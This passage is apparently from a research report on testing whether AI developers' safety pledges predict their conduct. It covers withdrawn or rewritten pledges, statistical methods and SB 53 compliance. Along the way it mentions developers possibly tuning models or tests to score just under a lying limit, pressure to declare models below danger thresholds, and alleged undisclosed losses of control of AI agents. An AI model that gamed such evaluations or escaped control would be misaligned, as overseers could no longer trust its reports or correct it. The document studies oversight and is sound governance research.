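A forecaster who predicted that every company would publish would have been right about five of the nine, compared with seven for a forecaster who predicted that only signatories would. The pledge therefore seems to help predict which companies publish, but the evidence is weak. If signing made no difference and five of the nine companies published, there would still be a one in six chance that both non-signatories were among the four that did not.

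A third forecaster, who ignored the pledge and predicted that only American-owned companies would publish, would have been right about all nine, so adding the pledge could not have improved the forecast. One possible reason is that California law has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

The nationality rule is easy to find once the outcomes are known, and it fails outside this group, because Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada all published frameworks. But it shows how a pledge with a 71% compliance rate can add no predictive value beyond a simple benchmark.

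## How should a test treat a promise that is rewritten before it falls due?

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Suppose a company promises in 2023 to stop training any model that passes a danger threshold until certain safeguards are ready. By 2026 its newest model is close to the threshold and the safeguards are not ready, so the company publishes a new policy without the promise and continues training. The company has complied with its policy throughout, but anyone who relied on the 2023 promise to predict what it would do in 2026 was wrong.

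The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger thresholds. The experts who graded the companies called this "moving goalposts". Economists studied a similar problem in government policy decades earlier.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government's best plan can stop being its best plan once people have acted on it, a problem they called time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government does not want anyone to live on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but if people build houses anyway, it will prefer defending the houses to letting them flood, and people who foresee this will build.

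Robert Barro and David Gordon later put the monetary version into a simple formula. Suppose a central bank wants to minimise this cost:

cost = π² − 4(π − e)

Here π is inflation and e is the inflation the public expects. Inflation does harm, but unexpected inflation temporarily raises employment, which the bank wants. If the bank promises zero inflation and the public believes it, keeping the promise gives a loss of 0, while allowing 2% inflation gives a loss of 4 − 8, or −4, which is better for the bank. Its best choice is 2% whatever the public expects. The public works this out and expects 2%, so the bank gets 2% inflation with no gain in employment, for a loss of 4. It would have done better if it could have bound itself to its promise.

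A developer's safety pledge has the same weakness. Much of the benefit comes early, when the pledge helps the company recruit staff, win customers and reassure governments. When the time comes to pause, the company compares only the costs still ahead. If pausing would cost it $5 billion in sales and dropping the pledge would cost it $1 billion in lost trust, it has a financial reason to drop the pledge, however sincere the pledge was.

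This implies that developers would tend to drop promises when keeping them is about to become difficult. Gallagher recounts that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, writing that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Anthropic dropped its pause pledge 19 months later.

### Delphic and Odyssean statements

In 2012 Jeffrey Campbell and three colleagues divided central banks' statements about future interest rates into two kinds. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and what the bank will probably do. Odyssean guidance commits the bank to a course of action even if it later wants to do something else, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. A bank breaks its word only when it abandons Odyssean guidance, since Delphic guidance that proves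 wrong is just a bad forecast.

Listeners often cannot tell which kind they are hearing. In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5% and the outlook for inflation remained low. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, it dropped the threshold and said that its intentions had not changed. It then kept the rate near zero until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%. The Fed had rewritten its guidance just before unemployment reached the threshold, yet it still did everything the original wording had led people to expect. A researcher therefore has to record both the change to a statement and what the institution does afterward.

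### How developers changed their wording

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pausing | "we will pause training until we have implemented" the required security (May 2025) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its safety recommendations (February 2026) |
| OpenAI: releasing models | No release above "medium" risk (December 2023) | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk (April 2025) |
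| Google DeepMind: safety cases | "will be updated" (version 2) | "may be updated if deemed necessary" (version 3) |
| xAI: telling the police about threats | "immediately" (February 2025) | "we may notify" (August 2025) |

Anthropic's earlier pledge was firm but had an exception. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to protect its most capable models from theft to a level called the ASL-3 Security Standard, and to pause if a model in training became too capable before those protections were ready. Under a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

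Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary in two situations: when it clearly leads its rivals, and when it has strong evidence that all its relevant rivals have contained the risk of catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from looser ones and will tighten them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

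Version 3.0 also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". These are closer to Delphic guidance, but outsiders can still check how accurately they predict what Anthropic does. On 2 April 2026, 37 days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of the goals. One was to launch some ambitious research projects, which is much easier than completing them.

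OpenAI's change is harder to judge. The company had said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks. The two rules differ less than their wording suggests, because the earlier rating took safeguards into account. OpenAI could have rated a dangerous model "medium" and released it if the safeguards were good enough.

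OpenAI loosened its requirements more clearly by allowing itself to adjust them if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase, as The Decoder reported. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review, praised the new version's clearer structure but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

Google DeepMind and xAI made the changes in the table without explaining them, according to Stelling and colleagues. Google DeepMind also removed a numerical example from one of its thresholds. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while the later version refers only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may improve its internal practice while simplifying its public documents, so weaker wording does not prove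 that its conduct has weakened. But if the company gives no reason for the change, outsiders have little basis for judging whether it has.

### The argument over Anthropic's change

Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

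Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason. He said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting that one had crossed a threshold could force a very costly slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic gave in to it. If he is right about the incentive, a pause pledge can distort the test results that are supposed to trigger the pause. A company that explained away every warning sign would never have to pause, and an outsider would find no broken promise.

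Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that changing the pledge broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy always allowed revisions and contained the footnote about rivals. Williams and Freund accept that the pledge was conditional, but say that Anthropic gave the impression it was binding and did not correct that impression. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and concluded that it was better for the company to admit it would not than to leave in place a promise it would not follow.

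The two sides largely agree on what matters for a predictive test. Anthropic was entitled to revise the policy, and the policy was a poor guide to what Anthropic would later be willing to do. A forecaster who read the footnote in 2025 should already have given the pledge less weight.

A company can also change how it interprets a promise without rewriting it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. This is another reason for researchers to decide in advance what each promise requires.

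### Three ways of counting withdrawn promises

Suppose a developer made 20 promises. It kept eight, broke four and withdrew the other eight before they fell due.

| Withdrawn promises | Calculation | Rate kept | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 8 / 12 | 67% | How reliable promises are if they last until they fall due |
| Counted as failures | 8 / 20 | 40% | How often a promise lasts and the developer keeps it |
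| Counted as kept | 16 / 20 | 80% | How often the developer avoids breaking a rule in force |

A regulator enforcing a company's current policy might reasonably use the 80% figure. Someone deciding today whether to rely on a promise due in two years needs something closer to the 40% figure, because the company may withdraw the promise before then.

A developer can exploit the first and third methods. If it had left all eight promises in place and broken them, its rate would have been 8 out of 20, or 40%, by any method. Withdrawing them first raises its rate to 67% if withdrawals are left out and to 80% if they count as kept, even though its actions are the same. If it had also withdrawn the four promises it broke, it would have had a perfect score by either method.

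Counting every withdrawal as a failure can be unfair, since a company may do what it originally promised anyway, as the Fed did. Researchers can deal with this by comparing the company's later conduct with the original wording. Medical researchers do something similar when they analyse patients according to the treatment they were assigned, even if some stopped taking it. If the developer carried out three of its eight withdrawn promises, its rate would be 11 out of 20, or 55%. The same figure comes from combining two separate forecasts:

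Pr(done) = Pr(promise lasts) × Pr(done if it lasts) + Pr(withdrawn) × Pr(done if withdrawn)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.375, or 0.55. Separating the parts shows whether a developer's promises fail mainly because it breaks them or because it withdraws them.

Some promises, such as a pledge to pause at a threshold that the company never reaches, remain unresolved under any method. A promise that a company breaks and then rewrites is easier to score, because it still counts as broken. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months, but the earlier round still missed the deadline that applied at the time.

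### Measuring how long promises last

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, can also measure how long promises last. The researcher follows each clause of a policy from the day the company publishes it to the day the company changes it. The hazard is the share of surviving clauses that change in each period:

hazard = clauses changed during the period / clauses in force at its start

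The chance that a clause lasts to a given age is the product of the shares of clauses that survive each period up to then. The table shows 40 invented clauses over two years.

| Age of clause | In force at start | Changed | Left the study unchanged | Hazard | Chance of lasting this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 months | 40 | 2 | 8 | 5% | 95% |
| 6–12 months | 30 | 3 | 2 | 10% | 86% |
| 12–18 months | 25 | 5 | 5 | 20% | 68% |
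| 18–24 months | 15 | 3 | 0 | 20% | 55% |

The 15 clauses that left the study unchanged had been published too recently for the researcher to follow them any longer. Statisticians call such observations censored. Only 13 of the 40 clauses changed, so a simple count gives a survival rate of 68%. That figure is too high, because it treats a clause followed for six months as if it had lasted two years. The survival calculation counts each clause only for as long as the researcher could observe it, and estimates a 55% chance of lasting two years.

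Real policies include the dates needed for this test. For example, the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The table tracks six clauses across those versions.

| Clause | In force from | Changed | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | 19 September 2023 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Interval extended to six months |
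| Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | 19 September 2023 | 24 February 2026 | 889 | Replaced by promises that depend on rivals |
| Protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders | 15 October 2024 | 14 May 2025 | 211 | Insiders excluded |
| Make a safety case for models that can replace a junior researcher | 31 March 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 330 | Became a recommendation |
| Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | 24 February 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 134 | Reduced to at least 200 employees |
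| Let staff raise safety concerns despite any non-disparagement agreement | By 14 May 2025 | Unchanged on 8 July 2026 | At least 420 | Still in force |

These clauses illustrate the method and are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often Anthropic changes its promises. To estimate that rate, a researcher would have to track every clause, including the many that never changed.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as a change. In Anthropic's first policy, the exception to the pause pledge covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. If that counts as a change to the pledge, the pledge lasted 392 days rather than 889.

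A test should count strengthened promises separately from weakened ones. Otherwise, a company that kept improving its policy would look unreliable. Anthropic strengthened its policy in April 2026, for example, by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

### Telling learning from retreat

A company may weaken a clause because it has learned that the clause was badly designed, or because it wants to escape a promise that has become burdensome. Researchers cannot observe the motive, but the two explanations predict different patterns.

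| Evidence | If companies are learning | If companies are retreating |
|---|---|---|
| A model approaches a threshold | Clauses become both stronger and weaker | Clauses mostly become weaker |
| A rival releases a comparable model | Little effect on the hazard | Weakening becomes more common soon afterwards |
| The clause is expensive to keep | Cheap and expensive clauses change about equally often | Expensive clauses change more often |
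| Notice of the change | Often weeks or months, with reasons | Little or none |
| What replaces the clause | Another promise that outsiders can check | Vaguer wording, or nothing |

The first three can go into a regression that predicts the hazard in each period:

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b₁(threshold near) + b₂(rival's release) + b₃(cost of keeping the clause)

Here h is the hazard of weakening. If h is normally 5% and b₁ is 1.1, being near a threshold triples the odds of weakening and raises the hazard to about 14%. The researcher would then run the same regression for strengthening. If both hazards rose by similar amounts near thresholds, companies might just be revising clauses when they first have to use them. If only the hazard of weakening rose, that would be better evidence of retreat.

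Timing by itself can mislead, as a change at Anthropic shows. The company excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the standard. It said that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risks the standard was meant to reduce. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

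The second change concerned models that could do the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. Reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to make a safety case. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the obligation. This is consistent with Anthropic retreating from a promise that was about to fall due. But Anthropic also revised the new threshold in April and July, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize", which suggests that the measurement problem was real. It had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, as it had promised when it launched the previous one.

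OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is harder still to classify. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its forthcoming Astra model might reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it was rewriting its framework at the time, but it was also adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reports that it also paused some training. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the threshold. A regression that recorded only "threshold near, framework rewritten" would classify this the same way as dropping a pause pledge.

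A rival's release is also ambiguous when the original promise made an exception for it. A company that relaxes its safeguards under conditions it set out in advance has followed its stated policy. Researchers should therefore code the exception as part of the promise and check whether the company used the exception or, as Anthropic did, replaced the whole clause.

A company that has to announce changes well ahead cannot drop a promise on the day it becomes inconvenient. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish new versions "before any changes take effect". In version 3.0, it promised to do so "prior to or on its effective date", and it published version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. A researcher could decide in advance to accept a withdrawal only if the company announced it at least 90 days before it took effect, and to hold the company to the original wording until then.

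Even with good variables, the sample would be small. Anthropic changed or removed many clauses at once in version 3.0, so 30 altered clauses might reflect a single decision. The researcher should group clauses by revision when calculating margins of error.

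## How would a full predictive test of AI developers be built?

A research team would start with a table in which each row records one company, one promised act and one due date. If the company later rewrites the promise, the row keeps the original wording and date. A promise to do something "with every new model" gets a separate row for each model. The outcome is 1 if the company did what it promised on time and 0 if it did not.

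The table also needs rows for companies that made no promise. If five developers promise to publish a safety framework by February and four others don't, all nine get a row for the same act and date. Without those extra rows, the team could compare firm promises with vague ones, but could not tell whether companies that made a promise were more likely to act than companies that made none.

Everything else in the row must have been public by a fixed forecast date, such as 90 days before the act is due. Outsiders rarely know that far ahead when a model will come out, so for acts tied to a release, the team could instead forecast on the first day of each quarter.

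### The model

Central bank researchers use an ordered probit because a bank can cut, hold or raise its rate. A promised act either happens or does not, so a logistic regression is enough:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁S + b₂R + b₃V + b₄C + b₅L

Here p is the chance that the company does the act on time, and the inputs are:

- **S, the statement:** from 0 for no promise to 3 for a promise that outsiders can fully check
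- **R, the company's record:** the share of similar acts it has done on time before
- **V, its rivals:** the share of competitors that already do the act
- **C, the cost:** 0 for cheap, 1 for moderate and 2 for expensive
- **L, the law:** 1 if a law requires the act and 0 if not

Suppose the team estimates a = −1, b₁ = 0.5, b₂ = 2, b₃ = 1, b₄ = −1 and b₅ = 2. Suppose also that a company has done half of its similar acts on time, half of its rivals do the act, and the cost is moderate. If the company makes a fully checkable promise and no law applies, the right-hand side is −1 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 − 1 + 0 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

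| Chance that the company does the act | No promise | Checkable promise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law requires it | 38% | 73% | 35 points |
| A law requires it | 82% | 95% | 13 points |

The coefficient on the statement is the same in both rows, but the promise improves a forecast much less when the company already has to do the act.

The benchmark is the same regression refitted without S. The team compares the two models' Brier scores on promises not used to fit either one. It could fit both models to promises due by the end of 2026 and forecast those due in 2027, as someone would when forecasting companies they already follow. It could also leave out one company at a time and forecast that company's conduct from the others'. This is harder, because the models are fitted without data on whether that company tends to be late.

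Five inputs are already a lot for this field. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each input, so the team needs about 50 broken promises. If developers break a quarter of their promises, that requires about 200 rows.

### Failures that nobody sees

Some outcomes will be recorded incorrectly because the public never hears of a failure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control. If that is right, a team relying on public disclosures to test a promise to keep AI agents under control would have missed about two-thirds of the failures.

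Undisclosed failures can also reverse a result. Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 30 times. One has promised to be open and discloses 25 cases, while the other has made no such promise and discloses five. In the public record, the developer that promised openness appears to lose control of its agents five times as often.

The team should therefore leave out promises whose failure an outsider would probably not notice, and limit its conclusions to visible acts. It could include more promises if developers disclosed more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists information that developers could release about the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of the models they use internally. The list is meant for both public documents and private reports to regulators, but only the public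 documents would help an outside team.

### An example with five invented promises

The table shows forecasts for five invented promises by five invented companies.

| Promise | Kept? | Benchmark forecast | Forecast with statement | Benchmark error, squared | Error with statement, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: publish a safety report | Yes | 70% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B: let outsiders test a model | Yes | 60% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
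| C: release an old model's weights | No | 60% | 30% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| D: review its safety framework | Yes | 80% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| E: delay a model until safeguards are ready | No | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | **0.180** | **0.128** |

Adding the statements improves the Brier score by 0.052. Most of the gain comes from company C. It said only that it "hoped" to release the weights, which lowered the model's forecast. Adding the statements made the forecast for company E worse, because the company broke a firm promise.

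The gain on individual promises ranges from −0.24 to 0.27, so an average of five is imprecise. Its standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary by chance, is 0.083, which is larger than the average gain itself. If later promises varied as much, the team would need about 50 for a gain of this size to be twice its standard error, and about 100 for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

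Developers can raise their compliance rates by making promises that are almost impossible to break, but such promises would add little to the measured predictive value of their statements. If the benchmark already gives an act a 97% chance and the promise raises that to 99%, the Brier score improves by only 0.0008 when the developer performs the act.

Some promises are too vague for anyone to judge whether the company kept them. These have no outcome, so the team has to leave them out of the regression, but it should report how many there were. Otherwise, a company that made two clear promises and 50 vague ones would look the same as a company that made only two clear promises.

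### Why 480 scores are worth about 71

The need for 100 promises assumes that each one is independent, and promises by the same company are not. A developer with a well-staffed safety team will probably keep several of its promises, and one in financial trouble may break several at once. Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of scores per company, and ρ is the correlation between two scores for the same company. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave 16 companies 30 scores each, or 480 in total. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 480 scores carry about as much information as 480 / 6.8 ≈ 71 independent ones.

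| Correlation within companies | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 480 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 123 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 31 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 |

The published results allow a rough estimate of the real correlation. If all 480 scores were independent, the companies' totals would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 19.5 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.12 and an effective sample size of a little over 100.

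Collecting more promises from the same companies soon adds little information. With a correlation of 0.2, increasing the number of indicators from 30 to 100 would bring the total to 1,600 scores but raise the effective sample only from 71 to 77. With 16 companies, the effective sample could never exceed 16 / 0.2, or 80, independent scores.

This arithmetic applies to overall averages and to comparisons between companies, such as whether members of an industry group keep more of their promises. Comparing a company's firm promises with its own vague ones loses much less precision, because whatever makes that company reliable or unreliable affects both. A good sample would therefore include many kinds of promise from each company.

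### Permutation tests

The usual formulas for statistical significance are unreliable with so few companies. In a permutation test, the researcher instead shuffles the labels in every possible way, recalculates the result each time, and counts how often chance alone produces a result at least as strong as the one observed.

In the invented example, if statements were useless for prediction, each promise would be as likely to show a loss of a given size as a gain. Five promises give 2⁵, or 32, combinations of gains and losses. Nine of these combinations have an average gain of 0.052 or more, so a gain at least that large would occur by chance 28% of the time. In a real test, where each company has several promises, the researcher would reverse the signs of all of a company's gains and losses together.

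The White House scores are a much more striking case. Of the 16 companies, the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. There are 8,008 ways to choose six companies from 16, so if membership had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this result would be 1 in 8,008.

That rules out luck as a plausible explanation, but it does not show that membership improved anyone's conduct. The forum's members include the largest and best-funded developers, which might have scored highest anyway. One of the 30 indicators was belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, so membership itself also earned some of the points. Removing that indicator would not change the result, because the lowest-scoring members were four points ahead of IBM, the highest-scoring non-member.

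A fairer test shuffles membership only among companies that signed the White House pledges at the same time. All six members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023, and the seventh, Inflection, had the lowest score of that group. A non-member picked at random from the seven would have the lowest score one time in seven. The later signatories don't affect this comparison because none of them was a member. Allowing for the signing date therefore raises the probability of getting this result by chance from one in 8,008 to one in seven.

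*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has already used a permutation test on developers' safety frameworks. It compared successive versions of the frameworks with the companies' accounts of what had changed. A change counted as "silent" if readers could not tell from the company's account which commitment had changed and in what direction. Across eight revisions, 64% of important changes were silent.

The company explained the changes in ordinary prose in three of the revisions and published an itemised list in the other five. The silent share was 70% with prose and 61% with lists. There are 56 ways to choose three revisions from eight, and the test gave a probability of 13%, too high to rule out chance. The lowest probability it could have given was one in 56, or 1.8%, if the three prose revisions had had the highest silent shares. A team should work out this minimum before collecting any data,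 since with four companies in two groups of two it is one in six, too high for any result to rule out chance.

### Staggered signing dates

To test whether promises change conduct, researchers would ideally choose at random which companies make them. The closest substitute is to study a pledge that companies sign at different times. Researchers can compare the change in conduct at companies that have just signed with the change over the same period at companies that will sign later. Later signers are probably more similar to early signers than companies that never sign are.

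Signers must be compared with companies that have not yet signed. Suppose signing raises the share of models released with a safety report from 40% to 60% in the first year and to 80% in the second. Early signers go from 60% to 80% in the same year that late signers go from 40% to 60%. Both groups improve by 20 points, so comparing them suggests that signing had no effect on the late signers, even though it caused all the improvement in both groups.

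The White House pledges are poorly suited to this design because the two main groups signed only two months apart, and Apple alone signed ten months later. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, the July group averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the two extra months can hardly explain the 24-point gap. The researchers suspect that the July group's practices already fitted the pledges better.

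They also scored every company only once, after all of them had signed. A team could use web archives to reconstruct what each company published in early 2023. The Seoul commitments offer a longer interval, but the four companies that joined late are still a very small group.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 turned several of AI developers' voluntary promises into legal duties on 1 January 2026. This gave the companies a new reason to keep those promises, on a date they did not choose, so researchers can compare their conduct before and after. To account for other changes over the same period, researchers could also track the same companies' promises that the law does not cover, such as promises to pay outsiders who find flaws.

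Suppose that after the law passed, the share of newly compulsory acts that developers carried out rose from 60% to 85%, while the share for other promised acts rose from 50% to 55%. The estimated effect of the law is (85 − 60) − (55 − 50), or 20 percentage points. Like the before-and-after test of the Business Roundtable statement, this estimate assumes that both shares would have changed by the same number of percentage points without the law.

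SB 53's requirements also depend on company size. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue line must publish a basic transparency report but not a safety framework, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). There are far too few frontier developers for a researcher to compare those just above the line with those just below, as would be possible with hundreds of companies.

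Three other problems would remain even with good data. Companies knew from September 2025 that the law was coming, so some may have changed their behavior before it took effect. Lawmakers built the law around documents that leading developers were already publishing, so the increase may be small even if developers comply fully. And the penalty may be too small to change much. Gallagher contrasts the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

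A court could create a second experiment by striking the law down, because researchers could then see which developers kept publishing when they no longer had to. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, has sued over the law. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the company's chance of winning "probably pretty low", but warned that a win could undo the laws in three states.

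### Compliance since SB 53 took effect

The public evidence so far consists mostly of allegations by the Midas Project. None of them gives a compliance rate, but they show what a team would have to code.

The clearest case comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document the company published in May 2026. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI promised to give each new model a tier from one to three in every category, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers.

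OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project replied that the older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's own incidents had drawn attention to.

The coding is fairly easy, whatever a court might decide about the law, because the promised act was to assign tiers and none appeared in the models' safety reports. The 12 missing ratings (three models in four categories) probably reflect one decision not to use the system, so they should count as little more than one observation.

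The Midas Project also argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 in July without a transparency report, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an earlier allegation about the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. To turn such cases into a rate, a team would list every model the covered companies have released since January and check each one for a transparency report.

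Zhu's data allow a more systematic comparison of revisions before and after SB 53 took effect. The silent share was 60% in three revisions before that date and 67% in five revisions afterwards. It should have fallen if the law's duty to justify material changes made companies more open about what they changed.

That increase probably means very little, because different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and they moved in opposite directions:

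| Share of important changes that were silent | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |
| Both together | 61% | 63% |

The figures also leave out companies that published no account. According to Zhu, xAI made 44 important changes to its framework between December 2025 and June 2026 and did not explain any of them. It is uncertain whether this broke the law, because the act does not define a material change. The act also requires companies to give reasons for their changes but not to list them, so a company can comply with one paragraph about its general approach and leave readers to find the individual changes.

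California's Office of Emergency Services is due to begin publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. The summaries will not name companies, so researchers cannot use them in the regression. They may still help researchers estimate how many incidents are missing from the public record, if the state reports totals and defines incidents in a way that outsiders can also apply.

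### Companies that learn to satisfy the score

Once a measure matters, companies have a reason to meet it with as little effort as possible. xAI's framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

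One score just under a limit may be a coincidence, but with more models, a researcher could check whether scores bunch there. If the limit were 50%, and eight models scored between 45% and 50% but only one between 50% and 55%, developers would probably be adjusting either the models or the tests to get below the limit. In that case, the researcher would record as the outcome how the model behaves on a similar test that the developer did not choose.

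Companies can also choose what counts as a new model. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. It first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then later said it had done additional ones. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. A team could avoid relying on the company's labels by treating a model as new whenever its score on a public test rises sharply.

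A company can also make promises that are easier to keep. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the thinner framework it wrote for SB 53, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. The predictive test partly guards against this, since promises that anyone would expect a company to keep barely improve the forecasts. Someone still has to judge whether the promises are worth having.

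### Forecasting platforms instead of futures prices

Economists use futures prices to measure what investors expect a central bank to do. Forecasting platforms collect similar expectations about events that have no futures market, such as whether an AI developer will publish a report. Metaculus users estimate the probability of an event and earn points for accuracy, while Manifold users trade shares in possible outcomes with play money.

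If the forecast that a company will publish a report rises from 40% to 65% after the company promises to do so, the 25-point rise measures the promise's credibility. If the company then publishes, the later forecast has a squared error of about 0.12, compared with 0.36 for the earlier one, so the promise was also informative. The forecast made the day before the statement is the benchmark, and unlike a regression, it can reflect rumours, staff changes and anything else informed people know.

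One Manifold question concerns a real promise with a date. When xAI released the weights of Grok 2 on 23 August 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok 3 would be open source "in about six months". Manifold's *When will Grok 3 weights become publicly available?* asked traders to choose a period. At one point they put the probabilities as follows:

| Release of Grok 3's weights | Probability |
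|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 | 1.3% |
| January to March 2026 | 6% |
| April to June 2026 | 55% |
| July 2026 or later | 38% |

The promised six months ended in late February, so these traders gave Musk about a 7% chance of meeting the deadline, even with an extra month. A researcher would need the full price history to interpret this figure, since the same odds would show distrust in January, but by April traders would have known whether he had met the deadline. The market also had only about a dozen traders. Its rules count the release of any model with "Grok 3" in its name, including a smaller version, so xAI could have met them without releasing the model most people had in mind.

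Metaculus has had larger groups but fewer questions that suit the test. Its *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether any of the three would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training above a certain size for safety reasons. The 85 forecasters gave it a 2.5% chance. Anthropic had a conditional promise to pause at the time, but the forecast does not show whether people believed it. If they thought there was a 5% chance that a model would meet the condition for a pause, 2.5% means they expected the developer to pause half the time. If they thought the chance was 50%, they expected it to pause only one time in 20. To measure trust in a conditional promise, the platform must also ask whether the condition will arise.

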